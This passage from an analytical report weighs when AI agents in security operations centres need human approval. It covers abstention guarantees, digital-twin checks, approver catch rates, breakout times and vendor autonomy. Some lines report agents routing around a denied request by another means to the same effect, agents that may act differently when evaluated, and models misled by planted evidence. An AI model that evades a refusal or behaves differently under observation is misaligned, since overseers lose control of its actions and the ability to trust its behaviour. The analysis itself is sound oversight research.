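Suppose the predictions are 5, 5 and 6 steps. Their average is 5.33, and the squared differences from it add up to 0.67. The score is exp(−0.9 × 0.67 / 3), or 0.82, so the system abstains. If the predictions are whole numbers, any disagreement among the three produces a score of 0.82 or lower, so the threshold requires complete agreement. Hammar and colleagues describe the predictions 10, 12 and 11 in their example as similar, but the score is 0.548, so their own system would have abstained.

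Three identical predictions score 1 and pass, even if all three are wrong. The formula compares only the predicted times, not the actions, so a model could propose isolating the infected server, isolating the healthy file server and wiping a drive, predict five more steps after each, and get a perfect score. Three good actions can also fail the test if one completes two stages at once, as a traffic filter can in a denial-of-service attack. Hammar and colleagues note that a SOC could add its own constraints, such as keeping a particular service available, which would catch some of the bad actions that pass the test.

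In the researchers' test on 25 past incidents, which again used a fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the framework's average hallucination rate was 0.02 with abstention and 0.06 without it. The study's definition of hallucination includes actions that lengthen the recovery, such as shutting down an unrelated system, so the rate should reflect some harmful actions as well as useless ones.

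The system asked for feedback 2.24 times on average, presumably per incident, and 1.13 of those requests were unnecessary, so about half of its abstentions interrupted a response that was going well. If something can answer the requests, these interruptions seem a fairly small drawback compared with the benefit of removing two-thirds of the hallucinated actions from a system that would otherwise act alone.

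### What the 5% guarantee covers

The framework also comes with a guarantee, which Hammar and colleagues describe as an upper bound of 0.05 on the probability of hallucination. To set the threshold, they collected 100 sets of candidate actions in which the action the system would have chosen was hallucinated. They then set the threshold high enough for the system to abstain in nearly all of these cases. For a 5% limit, the proof requires at least 96 of the 100 sets to score at or below the threshold.

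Because the calibration set contains only hallucinated cases, the bound has a narrower meaning. It limits the chance that the system acts when the proposed action is hallucinated. A SOC would usually want to know something else, namely what share of the actions that run are hallucinated. If *q* is the share of proposals that are bad, *a* the share of bad proposals that pass and *b* the share of good proposals that pass, the answer is

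*qa* / (*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*)

The table takes *a* as 5%, the most the guarantee allows. The other inputs are illustrative.

| Bad proposals (*q*) | Good proposals that pass (*b*) | Executed actions that are bad |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 70% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 30% | 14.3% |
| 80% | 30% | 40.0% |

The first row might describe a familiar type of attack. In a test reported in August 2026, another fine-tuned model from the same line of research proposed an action that fell short of the reference action in 22 of 150 cases, or 15%. The other rows are closer to what might happen with an unfamiliar attack, where the model proposes more bad actions and its predictions for good ones vary more. The guarantee holds equally in all three rows, so the SOC can't use it to detect a shift from the first row to the last.

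The measured results are hard to reconcile with the 5% figure. The share of actions that were hallucinated was 6% without abstention and 2% with it. If at most 5% of bad proposals and 70% of good ones had passed, the rate with abstention should have been at most about 0.5%. The difference might be partly due to chance, and also to repeated attempts, because the system generates new candidates after each round of feedback and the calibration cases don't represent those later rounds. If every round produced a bad proposal with an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed within eight rounds would be 34%. Feedback should make later proposals better, but the proof of the 5% limit doesn't cover that improvement.

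The proof also assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are independent draws from the same distribution, so a hallucination in the next incident must resemble those in the calibration set. This assumption could fail with new malware, a different log format, a model update, or evidence that an attacker planted to make the model consistently wrong. Hammar and colleagues got their calibration cases by prompting the model about example incidents and checking the proposed actions by hand. If several cases came from the same incident, the 100 cases contain less information than 100 independent ones would.

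Even if the assumption holds, 5% is an average over all the calibration sets a SOC might collect. If each set has only 100 cases, about one set in 20 would produce a threshold that lets through 9% or more of bad proposals. A SOC would need more cases to get a more dependable limit, and would have to collect them again whenever it changed the model or the prompt.

### Where the feedback would come from

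Abstaining only prevents a bad action. To get a better one, the framework needs an explanation of why the proposed action would or wouldn't work, which it adds to the prompt before the model tries again. In the experiments, this explanation was a short text about the action the system would have taken. The incidents were recorded logs rather than live systems, so the text probably depended on reference plans the researchers had written, which a SOC doesn't have during an attack.

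Hammar and colleagues suggest checking by looking in a database, asking a security expert or running a test on a copy of the network. A lookup is fast and can show, for example, that a vulnerability doesn't affect Windows XP, but it can't show whether a particular server is infected. Consulting an expert only when the framework is unsure might be a good arrangement, but it isn't automatic.

The experiments also suggest that the model can need a lot of feedback to find the best action. In a separate measurement, the quality of its choices stopped improving after about eight rounds per step. The researchers prove that repeated feedback eventually leads to a consistent set of good candidates, but their proof assumes that the feedback is right on average and that the model learns from it as an ideal statistician would. A SOC can't take either assumption for granted.

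### Running the action on a copy of the network

The most thorough automatic feedback comes from a digital twin, an isolated replica of the affected machines, services and settings. Gao, Li and Hammar (2026) explain in *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* that a SOC could build a twin of a cloud system from snapshots of its components. Their agent runs each proposed action in the twin and treats any action that fails there as taking infinitely long, so the planner never chooses it.

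In tests on a five-server network, with three attacks run 50 times each, the agent recovered the network in about 90% of runs. Four leading models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8) each recovered it in less than 75%, and two earlier LLM-based response systems in 50% to 65%. One of those two systems uses lookahead without a twin, so the comparison is some evidence that running the commands helps beyond having the model simulate them. It also suggests that the 3% failure rate for lookahead on recorded incidents, where nobody ran the plans, was too optimistic.

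A second study, *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (Gao, Chen and Li, 2026), used a network of about 33 components. Its system checks each set of commands in two stages. It first confirms that the machines, files, services and network paths in the commands exist. It then runs the commands in the digital twin and checks that they had the intended effect. If every candidate set fails, the system does nothing.

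| Attack scenario | Recovery with twin checks | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | Planning time with twin checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 90% | 72% | 68% | 71% | 80 minutes |
| Experienced | 88% | 66% | 62% | 67% | 103 minutes |
| Expert | 86% | 59% | 55% | 60% | 107 minutes |

The researchers also judged success in the twin, so these figures don't show how often an approved plan would work on a real network. A trial counted as a recovery if the plan completed all six stages in the twin and its commands passed the twin's checks. The agent had tried its commands in the same twin before choosing them and could discard any that failed. Its success rate therefore mostly measures how often it found a plan that passed.

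A twin can also share the model's mistakes. In the larger study, the model first infers what the attacker did, and the software replays that attack in the twin. If the twin's alerts and services then differ from the real ones, the model can revise its account once. Revision raised the average share of the attacker's actions identified from 50% to 60% in the novice scenario and from 76% to 87% in the experienced one. In the expert scenario, the model had already identified all of them.

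In the novice scenario, the agent recovered the network in 90% of trials but missed about two-fifths of what the attacker had done. Responders may sometimes be able to clean a server without knowing how an intruder got in. But if the replayed attack leaves out a second infected machine, that machine is healthy in the digital twin, and a plan that ignores it can pass every check.

The twin's builder also has to keep it up to date. If it lacks a payroll program that depends on the server, a test on the twin will not show that isolating the server stops the payroll. According to the smaller study, every failed check also takes extra time, because the model has to write new commands and the software has to reset the twin. Running several copies in parallel would reduce this delay.

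The planning times in the table are far too long to contain fast ransomware. The agent took less than two and a half minutes on average to carry out a plan, so nearly all the delay came before the first action. The unassisted models were faster but still needed 29 to 90 minutes. These checks are better suited to steps that can wait, such as rebuilding the CryptoDefense server after someone has disconnected it. Looking up whether a target exists should take only seconds, so a SOC could apply that part of the validation to containment as well.

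## Human approval, its cost, and the actions that can do without it

Automatic checks let some bad actions through, so a person usually has to approve the actions that pass. Approval helps only if the person notices the mistake, and the attack continues while the request waits. Whether an action needs approval therefore depends on how many mistakes approvers catch and how much damage an intruder can do during the wait.

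### What approvers catch

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest recent test of human approval in software development, a study of the company's coding agent, which can ask for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. A classifier that Anthropic offers in place of the prompts blocked 89.0% of the same commands. Testers stopped only six commands that the classifier allowed, so using both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

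Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The testers also had little to lose because they worked in an artificial environment, which probably matters a good deal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount contrary information, appears to vary in size with the task, the interface and accountability. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used crowd workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. Evidence of the bias was much weaker or absent when experts did a task like their own work. A SOC analyst who will have to deal with a wrongly isolated server should therefore catch more than 13.6% of bad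 actions, but it is unclear how many more.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of these prompts concern safe commands that a careful reviewer would also approve, so the high rate alone doesn't show carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, which suggests that they read a plan more closely than their hundredth command. The 39% doesn't measure caught mistakes, since some users may just want something else done. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure, which is normal during an attack.

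Part of the problem is that approval prompts can show too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about AI agents and users' files, and lists user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of these, the agent ran with automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave too little information to judge the action. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in current products show only a line of raw command text.

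A SOC can ask for approval prompts that state what an action would do. If an agent proposed blocking 222.0.0.0/8 in the CryptoDefense case, an analyst could easily overlook the "/8" but would probably notice a statement that the rule blocks 16.8 million addresses. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests also showing how easily the user could recover from the action. According to the paper, agents look for another way to do the same thing after a person denies a request. If an analyst refuses to let an agent isolate the backup server, the agent might block the server's traffic instead, which has much the same effect. A refusal therefore has to cover the effect as well as the command.

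There is less evidence from security work, but it is somewhat more encouraging. In the university SOC described earlier, analysts dropped the agent's recommendation on 34 of the 70 tickets it flagged, so they were not accepting everything. But Banstola and colleagues introduced the agent under favourable conditions. Use was voluntary, managers had judged the analysts to be experienced, and the analysts had been briefed to treat the output as decision support. The analysts also used the agent on only about eight tickets a week.

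The Cloud Security Alliance reports that analysts using an AI investigation product from Dropzone AI were 22% to 29% more accurate and 45% to 61% faster than analysts working by hand. The test covered two alerts, one about cloud storage and one about failed logins. Google's analysts also wrote better incident summaries when they edited a model's draft. Averages like these can hide over-reliance, because assisted analysts gain whenever the AI is right, which may be most of the time.

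Analysts also make mistakes when no AI is involved. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of investigation agents, suggests that second-line analysts under time pressure typically detect 85% to 90% of real attacks and reject 70% to 80% of false alarms. It attributes these figures to "SOC operational data" and did not measure them, so they are a weak basis for comparison with its own agent, which scored 97.1% and 73.4%. If the estimates are right, and people judge an agent's requests as well as they judge alerts, approval would stop 70% to 80% of unjustified containment actions and 10% to 15% of justified ones.

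### The price of waiting

Breakout time is the period between an intruder's first access and their move to another machine. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that it averaged 29 minutes in criminal intrusions during 2025 and that the fastest was 27 seconds. CrowdStrike calls the average a 65% increase in speed from 2024, which implies about 48 minutes that year. In one intrusion, data theft began within four minutes of first access (SecurityBrief US, *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike*, 2026). CrowdStrike sells software for fast response, and its figures cover only intrusions that it observed.

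Breakout time also starts before any alert. If an alert arrives ten minutes into an average intrusion, the SOC has 19 minutes to investigate, approve and act. But an average is a poor guide to any single case. If breakout times followed an exponential distribution with an average of 29 minutes, an intruder who was still on one machine would have a 16% chance of moving on during a five-minute wait and a 40% chance during a 15-minute wait. CrowdStrike's figures don't establish that distribution, but the calculation gives a rough idea of how risky a short delay can be.

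There seem to be no published measurements of how long approvals take in a working SOC. The closest substitute is Canale's simulation, in which the median time to containment was 28.7 minutes when a person reviewed every alert. That is almost exactly the average breakout time. Sasha Slankamenac, the architect at Dariel, told IT-Online that an analyst can spend most of an hour gathering information before making a judgement. An agent can do much of that gathering, so a person should need less time to judge a well-prepared request.

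Human approval also requires someone to be awake to judge the request. In Help Net Security's *Using lightweight LLMs to cut incident response times and reduce hallucinations*, Hammar describes an on-call operator who gets a page at 2 a.m. and has to work out what is wrong. A SOC that approves requests in five minutes during the day may take much longer at night, and attackers can choose to attack then. SOCs should therefore measure approval times on nights and weekends separately.

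Waiting for approval sometimes does little harm. In the infection Hofman handled, encryption took a few hours, so the ransomware would have encrypted only a small part of the files during a ten-minute wait. Delay also does much less harm after the first step. If each of the six steps in the CryptoDefense response took ten minutes to approve, the approvals would add an hour, but the ransomware could reach shared folders only during the first ten minutes, provided no other machine was infected. Waiting for approval of the wipe or the operating system upgrade would mainly prolong the outage.

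### A rule for acting without approval

The threshold for isolating a machine on weak evidence, *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*), applies to any action that could run without approval. Here *p* is the probability that the action is right, *B* is the loss avoided by acting now, and *C* is the cost of a wrong action. This threshold is correct if an approver would catch every wrong action. If approvers catch only a share *k*, waiting for approval saves an average of *kC* per wrong action, so *kC* replaces *C* and the threshold falls. The table gives the threshold for a perfect approver, for one who catches 75% of wrong actions (the middle of the estimate in *SIR-Bench*), and for one who catches 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers. The dollar amounts are illustrative.

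| Action | *C* | *B* | Threshold, perfect approver | Approver catches 75% | Approver catches 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolating a laptop | 200 | 20,000 | 1% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Isolating a domain controller | 500,000 | 500,000 | 50% | 43% | 12% |
| Wiping a server | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 95% | 94% | 73% |

Isolating a healthy laptop interrupts one person's work for an hour or two, while leaving an infected one connected could let the attacker spread. At a threshold of 1%, a SOC would break even if it isolated 99 healthy laptops for every infected one, provided the mistakes were scattered. Ninety-nine isolations in one morning could close an office and overwhelm the help desk, which would cost far more than 99 times the $200 cost of a single mistake. Limiting isolations per hour keeps the calculation roughly valid.

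A domain controller is a server that checks logins for a whole network. Isolating a healthy one can stop everybody's work, and leaving a compromised one connected can give the attacker every account. Because the two losses are similar, the decision to isolate depends heavily on estimates that nobody can make precisely. The threshold would fall to 33% if *C* were half the figure in the table and rise to 67% if it were double. A few minutes of human review, or one more search, is probably worth the delay here.

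The threshold for wiping a server without approval depends on the steps already taken. If someone has made a complete image of the drive, a mistaken wipe might cost $20,000 in restoration work instead of $1,000,000, and the threshold would drop from 95% to 29%. If the server is already isolated and an hour's wait costs only $2,000, the threshold without an image rises to 99.8%. Quick containment therefore reduces the cost of waiting for approval of later actions.

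For expensive actions, improving careless approval saves much more than skipping it, even though a careless approver lowers the threshold for acting alone. Suppose an agent is right about 80% of the servers it proposes to wipe. Acting alone would cost $200,000 per proposal on average, and waiting for an approver who catches 13.6% of mistakes would cost about $213,000. With an approver who catches 75%, the average would be $90,000.

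### Why a model's confidence cannot stand in for *p*

An LLM will readily attach "95% confident" to a proposed action, but that number can be validly compared with the threshold only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 95% of the actions it labels this way turn out to be right. The model generates the number as text, like the rest of its answer, and nothing in that process ensures calibration. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five other government agencies, explains that developers typically train LLMs to produce output that people rate highly, and not to recognise when a question is beyond their knowledge.

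The confidence figure may also cover only part of the action. A model may report 97% confidence that a server is infected, but *p* is the probability that the whole action is right, including its target. If the diagnosis and the target are each right 97% of the time, independently of each other, the action is right only 94% of the time, which is just below the threshold for wiping a server.

Attackers can also raise a model's stated confidence in a wrong conclusion by planting evidence that seems to support it. Canale's confidence requirement, for example, reduced the simulated attacker's success rate, but not to zero.

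A SOC can make some use of a model's stated confidence by treating it as a score. It would group past proposals by stated confidence, find the share in each group that proved right, and use that share as its estimate of *p*. Whether to show approvers the number is a separate question. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that few studies examine how confidence signals affect analysts' decisions, particularly when one kind of error is much more serious than the other.

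### How a record can earn authority

A better estimate of *p* comes from the system's record in the SOC that will use it. The safest way to build that record is to run the system in parallel with the analysts, on live alerts, without letting it change anything. Software logs every action the system would have taken, and staff later compare them with what the investigation established. Live alerts matter because attacks are as rare among them as they will be after deployment. Analysts shouldn't see the system's proposed actions before deciding, or the comparison will partly measure their willingness to agree.

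Suppose the system makes no errors in *n* independent trials. If its true error rate were *u*, the chance of a clean record would be (1 − *u*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *u* that makes this chance 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *u*) is close to −*u* when *u* is small,

*u* ≈ 3/*n*

300 cases without an error support an error rate below 1%, and 3,000 support a rate below 0.1%. One error in 300 cases would raise the upper limit on the error rate from 1% to about 1.6%.

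A SOC whose system proposes isolating 20 laptops a week would collect 300 cases in 15 weeks and 3,000 in nearly three years. If the system proposes isolating a domain controller once a year, the SOC will never have a useful record for that action. Evidence therefore accumulates fastest for common actions, which are often the ones where a mistake does little harm. Simulated attacks can add cases for rare actions, but they cover only the kinds of cases that someone thought to simulate.

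Break-even is also a low standard for expensive actions. Based on the figures in the table, 62 cases without an error would show, with 95% confidence, that wiping servers without approval at least breaks even. But a system exactly at the threshold would wipe the wrong server about once in 21 attempts and save nothing on average. An organisation that could not easily absorb a million-dollar loss should demand a much longer error-free record.

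A clean record on one action is weak evidence of reliability on another, so a SOC should give the AI autonomy over one class of action at a time. *Tips for Leaders on Delegating Security Work to AI Agents* sorts actions into five classes: reading data, making changes the AI can undo, sending messages outside the team, spending money, and deleting. It recommends increasing the AI's autonomy over a class only with a documented track record, explicit limits, a business reason, and the approval of a named person. Each grant has an expiry date, and the SOC also sets a trigger for reconsidering it, such as staff undoing two of the AI's actions in a quarter.

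A parallel trial never runs the proposed actions, so it can't show whether an isolation command fails on some machines or whether the agent reports success when nothing happened. It also gives little evidence about later steps, which depend on the effects of earlier ones. After the trial, a SOC could let the agent act with approval, then let it isolate laptops in one department subject to a veto, and extend this only if staff rarely have to reverse its actions. Banstola and colleagues took a similar but less formal approach with their read-only agent. The two researchers used it for their own triage until they were comfortable closing tickets based on its output, and only then introduced it to other analysts.

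### When the record stops applying

The 3/*n* limit assumes that the cases are independent and that future cases will resemble them. Three hundred alerts from one phishing campaign are closer to one case than to 300, because a model that handles the first correctly will probably handle the rest correctly too.

A model update weakens the record because the new model may make different mistakes, so strictly *n* returns to zero. Rerunning saved cases can quickly show whether the new model fails where the old one succeeded, but it can't replace experience with new alerts. With a hosted product, the SOC may not even know that the model has changed, so buyers should ask whether the vendor will tell them.

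A new environment has a similar effect. An agent with a clean record at a bank may have learned nothing about Cloudflare tunnels run by students, and a company that buys another acquires a network its agent has never worked on. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend evaluating agents continuously under varying conditions, including changes in tools, models and access. They also warn that LLM agents may behave differently during evaluation. If an agent can tell that its actions have no effect, the parallel trial may not show how it will act later.

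Adaptive attackers are the hardest case because they choose the inputs. Three thousand clean cases show that the system handles ordinary alerts well, but they offer very little protection against an attacker who plants an explanation they already know will fool the system.

### What runs without approval in late 2026

Nearly all the public information on actions taken without human approval comes from vendors, and very little of it includes error rates. Aaron Bugal, a security officer at Sophos, told PCQuest that autonomous functions review, resolve and close more than half of the cases in the company's managed detection service. The service has more than 60,000 customers. Bugal also describes precautions that start before an investigation ends, such as stopping a suspicious process from spreading between systems or preventing a user from opening new sessions.

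*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) describes a product that closes emails it judges harmless, so that analysts see only the rest. In the trial, 167 outside analysts each sorted a queue of 25 emails. The agent had a precision and recall of 0.8 on this queue, so it missed one malicious email in five. The analysts who saw its verdicts could catch those misses because they still had to review every email, whereas the product would close the missed emails without showing them to its users. The researchers chose the queue, and the product may do better on ordinary mail.

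A representative of the vendor Exaforce says in Help Net Security's *I underestimated how fast security teams would trust AI to act* that teams usually start by approving each of the AI's recommendations, then let it act within set limits on the alerts that take the most time. One customer reportedly cut its average investigation time by 95%. That figure measures speed, and in the example given, the team could check the investigation's conclusion.

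| System | What it does without approval | Published error or reversal rate | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's automatic attack disruption | Isolates workstations and restricts or disables accounts | At most 1% of containment actions wrong | Microsoft |
| Sophos's managed service, per PCQuest | Closes cases and applies temporary restrictions | None given | – |
| Phishing agent in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* | Closes emails judged harmless | 20% of malicious emails missed in the trial queue | The trial's researchers |
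| Exaforce, per Help Net Security | Acts within limits that customers set | None given | – |

Microsoft's system is the only one in the table with a published error rate for containment, and it relies largely on conventional classifiers. No vendor gives a reversal rate, the share of actions that staff later undid. That figure would be easy to collect, but it would understate errors because people reverse only the mistakes they notice.

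In Elastic's own security operations center, triage agents that looked only at the current alert and the investigation records were about 60% accurate, according to the company's logs. Elastic published this figure as the starting point for an improved design. It shows that a plausible first deployment can make many errors, but it doesn't measure the accuracy of Elastic's current product.

Under the decision rule, an agent would need very high accuracy to close alerts without approval, even though closing an alert changes nothing on the network. If closing an alert saves $20 of an analyst's time and a missed attack costs $100,000, the agent would need to be right 99.98% of the time. The earlier script that closes every alert would fall short, at 99.8%. Showing that an agent's error rate is as low as 0.02% would take about 15,000 closures with no errors, each checked by a person. At ten minutes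 per check, that is 2,500 hours.

Closing an alert automatically loses nothing if nobody would have read it, and the Exaforce representative says that organisations adopted AI partly because alerts were going uninvestigated. This is a reasonable defence of automatic closure, but it covers only the alerts beyond the analysts' capacity. A SOC that uses it should check that its analysts spend the time saved on the remaining alerts.

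### What governments recommend

NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (SP 800-61 Revision 3; Nelson et al., 2025) suggests automating some eradication as well as the containment mentioned earlier. It also suggests authorising outside parties, such as internet providers, to act automatically in certain incidents. The guide labels these suggestions "considerations", but it gives the stronger label "recommendation" to letting staff select actions manually, instead of or in addition to automation. Its examples of automatic containment involve antivirus software, operating systems and network devices, so they only indirectly support letting an LLM agent act.

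The guide also suggests that containment criteria include how long a measure will last, from an emergency workaround that staff must remove within hours to a permanent solution. A SOC could apply this to an agent by making every automatic isolation expire unless a person renews it. This would limit the harm from a wrong isolation, but it could also reconnect an infected machine if nobody checked it in time.

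Guidance written specifically for agents is more cautious. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, released *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May 2026 with the US National Security Agency and counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They recommend that a person approve high-impact actions, and that organisations add checkpoints wherever errors could have serious consequences, such as for system resets, outgoing network traffic and the deletion of critical records. Operators or designers, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Requests to delete logs should wait until a person has reviewed them.

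The agencies probably don't mean the limit to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks literally, because they also give detailed advice on agents with powerful privileges, including short-lived credentials for high-impact actions. A literal limit would rule out most incident response, since even reading the logs exposes sensitive data. The agencies recommend giving agents more independence gradually and withdrawing it after failures. For actions of moderate risk, they suggest requiring approval from several agents, and adding a person when the stakes are high. Agreement between agents is weak protection if they all rely on the same incomplete search, as happened in one of AIDA's missed alerts.

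The agencies' advice that agents stop and escalate to a person when uncertain fits security incidents poorly. It is a safe default for an agent that pays invoices, but stopping during an attack lets the intruder continue. A temporary, reversible restriction, such as blocking new sessions for a suspicious account, may be a safer default while the agent waits for an answer.

### Approving every step, or only a few

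Hammar told Help Net Security that fully autonomous incident response is unrealistic in the next few years, because networks, attacks, security environments and regulations all differ. Models have improved since he tested his system, but that doesn't make organisations' networks any more alike. AIDA missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts in Tsegai and colleagues' main test, but they still present it as support for analysts and recommend human review of high-impact decisions.

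Slankamenac takes the opposing view in IT-Online, arguing that if every step needs human approval, a SOC can automate the whole investigation and still have to wait for one person before it responds. He would let an agent gather evidence or isolate a single endpoint with little or no approval, and narrow its authority as actions become harder to reverse or have wider effects. People would set the thresholds and approve decisions with serious consequences. He also wants those limits built into permissions, so that an agent can't disable a privileged account without approval, regardless of its prompt.

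People pay less attention to approval prompts as the prompts accumulate, so requiring approval for every log search makes them less likely to notice a mistaken request to wipe a machine. Approving a plan once could reduce the number of prompts, but it would not catch a wrong address that the agent introduces later. Anthropic, which has moved further from step-by-step approval than most companies, still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

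Hammar objects to complete autonomy, which Slankamenac does not propose. In practice, they disagree mainly about the first containment step, where waiting for approval does the most harm. For an ordinary laptop, acting at once has less expected harm than waiting, provided staff can reverse the isolation quickly and the agent can't isolate many machines at the same time. For a domain controller, isolating it wrongly or waiting too long could each cause a large loss, and a SOC will rarely have enough past cases to know how reliable its agent is, so it makes more sense to have someone on call who can decide within minutes.
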